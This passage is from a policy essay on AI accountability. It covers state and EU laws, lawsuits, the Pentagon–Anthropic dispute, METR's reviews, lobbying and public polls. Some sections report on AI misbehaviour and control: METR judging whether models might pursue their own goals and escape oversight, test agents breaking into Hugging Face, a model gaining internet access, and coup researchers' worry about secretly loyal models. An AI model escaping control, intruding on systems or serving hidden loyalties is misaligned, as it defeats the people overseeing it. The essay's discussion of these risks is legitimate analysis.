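| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
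| Who enforces it | State attorney general | State attorney general, with a new oversight office in the financial regulator | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Power to stop a model | None | None | Commission can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall it |

Both American laws require companies to publish their plans for dealing with catastrophic risks, and California's also forbids them from making materially false statements about those risks. This is a real change from 2024, when the safety policies of OpenAI and Anthropic were voluntary. But companies still write their own plans, and a weak plan is mostly legal if the company follows it.

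The fines are tiny relative to the companies' value. OpenAI is reportedly valued at $1.25 trillion, so a $1 million fine is to it what an 80-cent fine would be to a person worth $1 million. A European fine could be large enough to matter. Alphabet had revenue of about $400 billion in 2025, and 3 percent of that is $12 billion.

In an early test of California's law, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's own published framework required. OpenAI said it had complied. Only the attorney general can sue under the law, so the group could not take the dispute to a judge. Customers who are served contaminated food also rely on officials to enforce safety rules, but they can sue the shop themselves.

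Congress has passed no general law on the safety of frontier models, though members have introduced bills. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. His order could not repeal those laws, but a state prosecutor weighing a case against an AI company now has to consider that the federal government might oppose her.

Tegmark is therefore right about permits and closures in the United States. He would be wrong about Europe, where the Commission can take a model off the market, though it has had that power for only four months. Meta refused in 2025 to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice, which companies can use to show that they comply with the law, but it is still bound by the law itself. Even in the United States, the comparison leaves out the laws that apply to every business, which have cost AI companies far more than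 SB 53 has.

### Prosecutors and judges

On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, following a similar suit by Florida in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they say the company presented ChatGPT as safe, particularly for children, when it wasn't. They allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

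Cases like these don't need a special AI law. States have long sued companies for misleading customers, and a judge can order a company to pay, change its conduct and hand over internal documents. Such documents revealed what the tobacco companies privately knew. But a lawsuit normally comes after the harm, which may be tolerable when the harm is a misleading advertisement but is no use if nobody survives. These cases are at an early stage, and OpenAI may win them.

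Copyright holders have already made an AI company pay. Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement with authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, and paid $450 million of it in August 2026, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. But the full settlement is less than 2 percent of what Anthropic raised from the public three months later.

Public officials had their greatest effect on OpenAI when it needed something from them. In 2024 the company planned to end the nonprofit's control of its business. OpenAI had begun as a charity, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware protect charities' assets, so it could not safely restructure over their objections. It dropped the plan in May 2025 after talks with both. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that his office had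 won concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized." The agreement that contains those concessions also gives Kolter's committee its power to halt a release.

Voters elect the attorneys general of both states, so elected officials overruled Altman on who would control his company. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI executives already rule. Officials would find this difficult to repeat at Anthropic, Meta or xAI, because those companies didn't begin as charities and never needed that kind of approval.

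Delaware has continued to scrutinize OpenAI. Its Department of Justice has served the company with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, over the July 2026 incident in which test agents broke into Hugging Face's systems (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). Ignoring a subpoena can lead to contempt of court, whereas an executive can decline an interviewer's question, as Altman did when Carlson asked for names.

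The Trump administration has tried to overrule an AI company by cruder means. In early 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain after the company refused to let the armed forces use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The label threatened Anthropic's business with every military contractor. On August 27 a federal judge in California ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation. Two months later, *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) still included "Trump risk" in its headline about Anthropic's filing for investors.

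That dispute undermines Carlson's claim that AI companies are more powerful than the government. Anthropic won because one branch of government enforced the law against another, and without that it would have had no comparable defense. The ruling also shows that the power to overrule an executive is not always good for the public. If the Pentagon had won, Amodei would have been more accountable to Trump's officials, but it would also have been easier to spy on Americans.

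### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Prosecutors and judges can't easily tell whether a model is dangerous. Some companies let outside specialists check, chiefly METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests what AI models can do and whether they might escape control. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR staff members Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own.

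Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such damage. They put less trust in Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. The models' limited capability is not very comforting, because models become more capable every few months.

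METR read a fuller version of the risk report than the one Anthropic published. Examples in the private version made the reviewers think that Anthropic monitored its models less effectively than the public evidence suggested. The public could therefore learn that the withheld material was unfavorable, but not what it contained.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or black out any part of it. To its credit, it did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions after the company's comments. But reviewers who need a company's permission to publish aren't fully independent, even if the company always gives it.

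The company then gave up some of this control and moved much closer to allowing on-site inspection. From mid-October, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), it gave a six-person METR team desks, company computers and nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk staff, and it could no longer veto the publication of METR's risk analysis.

The first results appeared on November 5. METR had studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and it could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk. But METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other AI developers move faster, which is plausible, since a reckless competitor could use a detailed account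 of how to speed up AI research. The redactions also mean that readers have to trust METR about much of what it found.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought that the models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. METR could only state its disagreement publicly, whereas a factory inspector who thought a boiler had passed its safe pressure might be able to make the owner shut it down.

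Criticism of that kind still has some effect. After METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report from February, Anthropic planned changes to the text, and METR (2026) published an updated review to reflect them. METR thus gives the public two parts of accountability, information and demands for reasons, but it can't impose consequences, and its reviews depend on Anthropic continuing to invite it.

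### The researchers OpenAI fired

Employees often know more about a company than any visitor does. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust." It said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

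The three researchers give a different account, accusing OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said the company had told him that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared that how OpenAI had talked about the dismissals was discouraging open disagreement about safety.

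Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can raise a legitimate concern and still share something he shouldn't, and an employer can enforce a genuine rule more eagerly against people who annoy it. Outsiders can't tell without seeing the messages, which OpenAI holds. But the episode shows that a company can decide by itself what counts as leaking rather than helping an evaluator, and punish the employee before anyone else considers the matter.

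California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to deal with it. It doesn't cover reports to a private evaluator such as METR. The three researchers might have other legal protections, but this one was written for a worker who goes to the authorities, and the authorities know much less about AI than METR does.

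Employees can force a chief executive to act if most of them unite. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff overruled its board in 2023, but three researchers could not save their own jobs in 2026. Employees are more likely to unite when their shares are at risk than when other people's safety is at risk.

### Money and access in Washington

Executives can also influence the people who might overrule them. In May 2026 news organizations reported that technology billionaires had persuaded Trump to drop a planned executive order on AI. If those reports are right, a few men who hold no public office blocked a government decision about their own industry. That is better evidence that AI leaders are a powerful elite than their presence at dinners or the inauguration. Trump could still have signed the order, so it is evidence of influence over him rather than control.

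It also counts against Bannon's preference for executive action over legislation. An order is quicker to make because it needs only the president's signature, but a lobbyist can stop it by persuading him alone. To kill a bill, the lobbyist has to win over a committee or many members of Congress in two chambers. Lobbying Congress can fail badly, as the Senate's 99 votes against the ban on state AI laws show.

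The companies are spending heavily on those members too. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and it wants light national rules in place of differing state laws. By early 2026, Meta had put about $65 million into its own committees to influence state elections. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Musk's spending of nearly $500 million on the midterms far exceeds these sums combined, but he has many interests besides AI.

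Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Any politician considering a similar bill would notice. The act was also weakened before it became law. The legislature had passed a version with maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. After companies lobbied against the bill, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the fines down to $1 million and $3 million, and the ban was dropped.

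In this case, critics can point to a specific rule, the companies that opposed it and the weaker rule that resulted. The evidence does not show that money alone changed Hochul's mind, because many people sincerely thought the original bill was too vague or wanted New York's rules to match California's. The companies also disagree with each other, and Anthropic is paying to elect some of the candidates Brockman's allies are paying to defeat. But voters who distrust both camps don't have $20 million to spend on these elections.

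### Pauses that executives choose

Altman and Amodei have recently restrained themselves. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now trains frontier models without a live internet connection and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

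In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that smaller research projects would continue. AI Futures Project forecasters estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days.

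Both decisions required a sacrifice, and they weaken the excuse that competition makes slowing down impossible. They are also modest evidence about motives, since a man who cared only for power would hate to give competitors six weeks. A critic could reply that Anthropic had just sold shares to the public and gained from looking careful.

An executive who can start and end a pause by himself is using the same discretion he would use to rush a model out, so such pauses are not evidence of accountability. Suppose that on September 25 Altman had decided that the pause was costing OpenAI too much. His board might have objected, but no American regulator could have demanded his reasons or kept the computers idle. The public knew about the pause because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

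In aviation, by contrast, a regulator can overrule a chief executive. After two of Boeing's 737 MAX airliners crashed, the American aviation regulator grounded the model in March 2019. Boeing wanted it back in service within months and lost billions of dollars while it waited. The regulator kept it on the ground for 20 months, until it had approved changes to the software and to pilots' training. Boeing's chief executive could object to the decision but not reverse it, and his board fired him before the grounding ended.

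A promise to stop doesn't make a company accountable if the company can withdraw it on its own. Anthropic didn't need permission from any public authority to drop its pledge to pause unsafe development.

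## Whether power should pass to governments, regulators or the public

Bannon wants Trump's government to decide which AI models companies may release. Other critics want to outlaw superintelligence until the public agrees to it, break up the companies, or take them into public ownership. Each plan would take power from men such as Altman and Musk and give some of it to others, who might also misuse it.

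### Government approval before release

In May 2026 more than 60 allies of Trump, including Bannon, asked him to have the government test the most powerful AI models and approve them before release. Humans First, a conservative group chaired by the Tea Party activist Amy Kremer, organized the letter. According to Axios' *Scoop*, the signatories wrote that America had not become great by allowing "unelected elites to experiment on the public without safeguards or accountability." WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems* reports that about three dozen church leaders signed. The signatories wanted Trump to act by executive order, according to The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*.

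The signatories compared advanced AI to nuclear materials and aircraft, which governments don't let people use on the maker's word alone. Requiring approval would fill a large gap, because a government agency, unlike METR, could hold back a dangerous model, and its officials wouldn't lose revenue by doing so. Voters, who can't remove Altman, could also punish a president whose officials approved a model that caused a disaster.

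But an executive order would give this power to the president, and Trump's officials soon showed how they might use it. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the administration had spent two months restricting some frontier models and selectively releasing others, with few rules and little transparency. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls. Officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers. Some of these interventions may have been wise, but without published rules, companies can't know what officials will accept, and the public can't tell whether officials are acting for safety or to favor or punish a company.

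Congress could reduce that danger by creating an agency with published standards and deadlines, whose decisions companies could appeal in court. Legislation is slower than the order Bannon prefers, partly because more people get a chance to object. The White House he was asking to act mostly wanted less regulation. Axios reported that even officials who favored testing models had backed away from requiring government approval.

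### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The Pentagon had already tried to overrule an AI executive that spring. It had begun using Claude in 2024 and had signed a $200 million contract with Anthropic in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security work but kept its bans on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

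In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to include an "any lawful use" term in its AI contracts. On February 24 he met Amodei and gave him three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on February 26, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts from the court's opinion.

Trump and Hegseth then went far beyond canceling a contract. They declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, told every federal agency to permanently stop using its products, and banned defense contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the judge called the government's record justifying these measures "slim."

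The government mainly argued that Anthropic might make Claude fail when soldiers needed it. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, wrote that the company could change the model's safeguards and weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. News reports in the court record linked the operation to the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that the Pentagon had misunderstood the conversation, and said it had no remote "kill switch."

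Because Hegseth relied on two laws, Anthropic had to fight in two courts. Judge Rita Lin, who ruled for the company in California in August, noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after supposedly deciding it was a saboteur, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). She concluded that officials wanted to make an example of the company for its "arrogance" in criticizing the government.

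Anthropic lost the other case on September 25, when an appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, voted two to one to uphold the designation under a broader 2018 law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the definition of a supply chain risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." He accepted that the company might have noble intentions, but reasoned that it shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version and that the Pentagon can't keep using an old one forever. The majority also decided that Hegseth had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI safety.

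Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant to stop deception and sabotage, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same label.

Lin's ruling stayed in effect, so Anthropic had won one case and lost the other. In October it asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case it had lost, arguing that the decision gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court has several times reversed panels that sided with a president, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s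 Case Next?*, thinks it will probably grant the rehearing.

The administration's supporters saw the dispute as a clear case of Amodei, an unelected executive, trying to overrule the government of Trump, whom voters had chosen as commander in chief. Eastman (2026) argues in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* that the Pentagon shouldn't have to rely on a supplier whose restrictions might interfere with essential operations. Anyone who agrees with Bannon that the American people, not the "tech bros," should control the country has to take this argument seriously, because a general can't run a war if a software company decides which lawful missions its product can be used for.

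Anthropic's defenders reply that refusing to sell something is different from giving orders. The Pentagon could buy elsewhere, and OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the February ban. Some conservatives also objected to the punishment. National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* called the label "plain old bullying." The word "lawful" is also less reassuring than it sounds, because American agencies have bought people's location data from brokers without a warrant, and AI could combine such purchases into a detailed record of almost everyone's life before any court considered whether that was legal.

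Research on coups supports part of each side's case. The Pentagon had good reason to worry about a supplier that could retrain its model, because the supplier could give the model secret loyalties. But Davidson and colleagues also fear presidents, and a president who wanted to do without reluctant soldiers and officials would most need autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Amodei refused to supply these, like an officer refusing a dangerous order, but he might change his mind next year, and a competitor might agree to supply them.

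Hegseth was therefore entitled to stop buying Claude, but not to ruin Anthropic for saying no. Neither he nor Amodei should make the final decision on whether the government may use AI to watch the whole population. Congress could forbid it, and a law would bind every supplier and every future president.

### A ban until the public agrees

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), organized by Tegmark's Future of Life Institute, calls for prohibiting everyone from developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in." It came out of a January meeting in New Orleans and was published that March. Bannon and Glenn Beck endorsed it, as did Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, and Ralph Nader, the left-wing consumer advocate.

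If the ban worked and bound every company, it would remove Amodei's reason for racing, which well-meaning executives can't do alone. It would also resolve Torres's objection about consent. Neither Altman nor a president could use a superintelligence to seize power, because nobody would have one.

Somebody would still have to decide when the two conditions had been met, and the declaration doesn't specify who. Many of the scientists who know most about frontier models work for the companies that want to build the next one. Excluding them would remove a conflict of interest but also a lot of knowledge. Public consent is even harder to define. Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) describes a poll of 1,004 likely voters in which 69 percent agreed with the prohibition, 9 percent disagreed, and about a fifth did neither. A company could probably get a different result by asking about a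 superintelligence that would cure cancer.

Ireland used a more careful method before it legalized abortion. A citizens' assembly of 99 randomly selected people heard from experts and campaigners and recommended changing the constitution. Voters approved the change in a 2018 referendum. The United States has no national referendums, but Congress could convene an assembly and then vote on its advice.

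Governments would also have to enforce the ban by inspecting large data centers at home and abroad. That would give more power to the inspectors and to any government that cheated without being caught. A president who feared a secret Chinese military project might exempt one of his own, which would then have no private competitors. The declaration tries to rule this out by requiring "democratic support, not unilateral corporate or government decree" for major decisions about AI's role in society. Bannon endorsed that principle in March and two months later asked Trump to regulate AI by executive order. Ordering safety tests is a much smaller decision than permitting superintelligence, but the principle should make Bannon uneasy about leaving either decision to one man.

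A ban would do little about the power the companies already have, since they could keep selling today's models. The declaration therefore also calls for avoiding AI monopolies, refusing bailouts, and imposing criminal penalties on executives whose systems cause catastrophes, but it gives few details. The Project Liberty Institute, which endorsed the declaration, noted that the parts on liability and competition would need more work before they became policy.

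### Breaking up the companies or owning them

Sanders said in October 2025 that he favored breaking up OpenAI. In 2019, his presidential campaign proposed that all large companies gradually give employees at least 20 percent of their stock and let them elect 45 percent of the directors. The Intercept reported in 2017 that Bannon, who was then working in the White House, wanted the government to regulate Facebook and Google like utilities. In June 2025, Bannon urged Trump to seize SpaceX under the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents wide powers over industry in an emergency.

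A breakup would make it harder for one company to gain the large lead that a chief executive would need for a coup. It would also leave each company with less money for lobbying. Separating Google's AI models from its search engine, for example, would stop the company from using profits from one to dominate the other's market. OpenAI is harder to divide because so much of it depends on one family of models. If each half kept a copy, two companies would be racing instead of one, and the careful one might feel it had to keep up with its more reckless rival.

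Employee ownership would suit Hightower's Amazon warehouse better than an AI company. OpenAI's employees already own a lot of its stock, so they have much the same interest as other investors in releasing profitable models.

Public ownership has the advantage that ordinary people would receive some of the profits if AI took their jobs. In August 2025 the American government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel without asking for a seat on the board. A similar stake in OpenAI might pay every citizen a dividend, but it would give them hardly any say over what the company built.

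Coup research suggests that full state control is the most dangerous remedy. Today a president who wants an AI system loyal to himself has to get a company to build it. If he controlled the company, he would need only a few obedient managers. A president who can take a critic's company also has more power than Musk, even if Musk has too much. Bannon called for the seizure of SpaceX on the day that Trump and Musk fell out in public.

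### Safety rules as the power grab

Some populists think the regulators are the elite to worry about. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic on X of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated company shapes the rules to serve its own interests. Sacks thought Anthropic was encouraging state laws that damaged startups.

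A year later, Wilcox (2026) made a similar accusation in the Blaze Media article *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom*. He wrote that Anthropic had pushed for federal restrictions that could hurt its competitors and had cast suspicion on open-weight models. The pseudonymous blogger Sundance (2026) went further in *Anthropic Outlines the AI Legislation Needed for Government Capture*, published on The Conservative Treehouse. He described Amodei's proposed legislation as a kind of "AI Patriot Act" that would let the government control AI and distribute its benefits while protecting Anthropic's lead.

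This suspicion has good precedents. From 1935 to 1980, new American trucking companies generally had to convince a federal commission that the public needed their service, and established truckers could object. Safety reviews could similarly keep out new AI companies, even if nobody intended it. Anthropic could easily afford a $20 million review, but a startup with $10 million in the bank could not.

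Sundance's best evidence is that Amodei urged Congress to pass three bills tightening controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. Anthropic would benefit if these controls slowed the Chinese companies that make the best open-weight models. But people with no stake in Anthropic also support such controls because they fear the Chinese military. Sundance weakens his case by claiming that Amodei told all his developers to stop work until January, although Anthropic had delayed only one large training run.

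The evidence on state laws mostly contradicts Sacks. Anthropic supported California's SB 53 partly because the law focuses on large companies, so it places little burden on a startup with a small model. Anthropic also disagreed with other large technology companies over a Massachusetts bill that would make developers hire independent evaluators every four months, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. Such rules would impose costs on both Anthropic and its strongest competitors.

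### Anthropic's leaked bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been showing congressional offices. The bill is a better test of the charge of regulatory capture than Amodei's essays because it shows what the company asked for in private.

Under the draft, no federal agency except the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and the department could block one only by persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk. The harm would have to be more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). A model secretly loyal to a chief executive might not meet this test, however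 dangerous it was, unless the executive's plans involved one of those three causes.

Independent evaluators would check the companies' models and report any imminent risk within 72 hours, but they could certify themselves and take payment from the companies they checked. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price.

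Hashim compares Anthropic's draft unfavorably with the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. That bill would require licenses for evaluators and make it easier to block a model. Anthropic's draft would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as safe. Under the draft, judges would have to consider how an order would harm the developer and its users. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry," pointed out that it didn't require judges to consider the harm from leaving the model on sale.

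The draft would also preempt, or override, state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports at frontier companies. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, had opposed preemption unless Congress passed a law that met a minimum standard. The company had also recently proposed a testing system like the one for aircraft. An airline can't fly a new type of plane until a regulator certifies it, whereas the draft would let a company release a model unless the government won in court.

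This is evidence of a company trying to shape the rules in its favor, but it doesn't fit the plot Sacks and Wilcox describe. A company that wanted to drive out smaller competitors would ask for expensive licenses and strict standards. Anthropic asked for rules it could easily comply with and its competitors could meet too. The populist critics were right to distrust a company that helps write its own rules, but they were mistaken in thinking the danger was too much regulation.

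Anthropic may have been defending itself against Trump's officials. Hashim sees the draft as the work of a company attacked by a "capricious executive branch". After the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, it was reasonable for the company to want a judge between itself and an angry official, and this is consistent with the coup researchers' fear of presidents. But the draft's protections against bad officials also make it hard for good ones to act in time. Congress could instead let an agency stop a model immediately and require a court to review the order within days.

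Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put existing ideas into legislative language for a few offices and left out some things the company wanted. He said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) answers that a company circulates a bill to show what it is asking for. Hashim did find some good provisions, including rules on companies' security and on AI that automates AI research.

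OpenAI deserves similar suspicion. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that OpenAI's proposal described preemption in much more detail than the tests and assessors meant to make the system work.

Even the FRONTIER Act would override some state laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called an earlier version the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought that overriding state laws would make it do more harm than good. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call (2026) that it would turn the minimum set by the states into a national maximum. Although one national law would be simpler for companies to follow, Congress should be slow to weaken state attorneys general, who are among the few officials who have overruled Altman.

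### Safeguards against executives and presidents

Davidson and colleagues propose safeguards that would restrain both company heads and heads of state. They want companies and governments to adopt rules against using AI to seize power, and to train AI systems to refuse to help with this even when their own leaders ask. Auditors would check the systems for secret loyalties. Several independent groups would have access to the most capable systems, so that a legislature, for example, could examine a president's plans with AI as good as the president's. Governments would buy from several suppliers, so that one disloyal model couldn't control every drone.

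| Remedy | Best argument for it | Who would gain power | What it would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government approval | People who don't profit from a model could stop its release | The president, if his officials decide alone | Published standards and quick appeals to a court |
| Ban on superintelligence | No executive, president or general would have one | Inspectors, and any government that cheated | Inspections abroad and a clear way to lift the ban |
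| Breakup | No company could easily get far ahead | The remaining competitors | Safety rules that bind all of them |
| Public ownership | The public would share the profits | Whoever controlled the public's shares | A barrier between owning the company and directing its models |
| Coup researchers' safeguards | A leader would need other people's cooperation | Auditors, courts and legislatures | Laws that a president can't waive |

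These remedies can be combined. If Bannon got the mandatory testing he wants, the testers could also look for secret loyalties. The Humans First letter gives bioweapons, hacking and market manipulation as examples, but not secret loyalties. A breakup would give an army more suppliers to choose from.

The Pentagon dispute shows a weakness in relying on several suppliers. An army is safer with three suppliers if one company's models might be disloyal, but if the president is the danger, he can replace a supplier that objects with a more willing one. Using several suppliers as a safeguard therefore depends on legal limits that apply to all of them, including limits on what the government may ask for.

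Sharing access is also risky. A model that could help a legislature detect a plot might also help a spy on its staff break into a power company. Under Davidson and colleagues' proposal, someone would have to decide who gets which abilities, and populists already criticize AI companies for making that decision.

Their safeguards would also rely heavily on auditors and technical experts, who are not elected either. Bannon's letter and the Pro-Human AI Declaration are vaguer, but they recognize that the public has a right to decide which risks to accept. Elected legislators could set limits on those risks and leave the testing to experts. Legislators would also have to make the limits binding on the president, which neither Bannon's letter nor Anthropic's bill attempts.

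## What the elite-power message does to public opinion and AI safety advocacy

Congress is more likely to bind presidents and AI companies if voters demand it, so AI safety advocates have a practical reason to ask whether attacking the companies' executives wins support for new laws. Pollsters have plenty of evidence that Americans distrust AI executives, but hardly anyone has tested what the elite-power message adds to that distrust.

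### Trust in the executives

*Key finding* (Ludwig, 2026) reported that 33 percent of American adults told Pew Research Center in November 2026 that they had confidence in the leaders of technology companies. That share was lower than for any other group Pew asked about.

Many young adults distrust individual AI executives. For a poll published in August 2026, CNBC and Generation Lab asked more than 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34, "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?" *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that 71 percent said they didn't trust Zuckerberg, 70 percent Musk and 69 percent Altman. Microsoft's Satya Nadella did best of the nine executives, but only 35 percent trusted him. About three-quarters distrusted Amodei, according to *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (The News International, 2026). It is odd that he did worse than Zuckerberg,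 who is far more famous and has had many more scandals, but some respondents may have said they didn't trust Amodei because they had never heard of him.

Some of the distrust is older than the recent media attacks. In June 2025, three months before Carlson's interview with Altman, the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) reports that 42 percent thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33 percent thought they did. Americans' unease about AI itself goes back further. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 37 percent told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI, and that figure has since passed 50 percent.

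The June survey doesn't show what people thought before the campaign began, because Bannon was already attacking the "oligarchs" in January 2025. No pollster appears to have asked the same question about AI executives both before 2025 and since. Lost jobs, suicides linked to chatbots, and data centers could also explain why opinion has worsened, and nobody has separated their effect from that of Bannon and Carlson.

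The right-wing hosts Bannon and Carlson may have persuaded their own audiences, but they seem to have had a limited effect on Republicans in general, who have not turned against AI companies as Democrats have. In the Harris Poll's ranking of corporate reputations, OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, according to Axios (2026). The Harris Poll attributes the wider gap partly to the Trump administration's embrace of AI and partly to Democrats' worries, including about a few companies holding too much technological power.

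### Who should make the rules

In an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). They are much less sure whom to put in charge of it. In Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, 44 percent trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, and 47 percent had little or no trust.

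Neither party has won voters' confidence on AI. NBC News surveyed 1,000 registered voters between February 27 and March 3, 2026, and found that 26 percent viewed AI positively and 46 percent negatively (Fortune, 2026). Asked which party was better on AI, 20 percent chose the Republicans, 19 percent chose the Democrats, and 33 percent thought neither was adequate (The Washington Times, 2026).

Voters seem to want states to keep the power to regulate AI. In a Morning Consult survey of about 1,800 registered voters, sponsored and reported by the advocacy group Tech Oversight Project (2026), 57 percent thought states should be able to pass AI laws to address local needs. Only 24 percent wanted to prohibit such laws so that companies wouldn't face a patchwork of rules. The question fairly gave a reason for each answer, but it began by mentioning Trump's executive order against state laws, so some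 respondents may have answered based on their opinion of him.

The most detailed party split comes from Blue Rose Research, a firm that tests messages for Democrats. For *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), it asked 6,265 people the first question below in December 2025 and 6,594 people the others in March 2026. The columns divide respondents by their 2024 vote.

| Statement or policy chosen | Harris voters | Swing voters | Trump voters |
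|---|---|---|---|
| "Things in America are rigged for the elite" | 88% | 67% | 41% |
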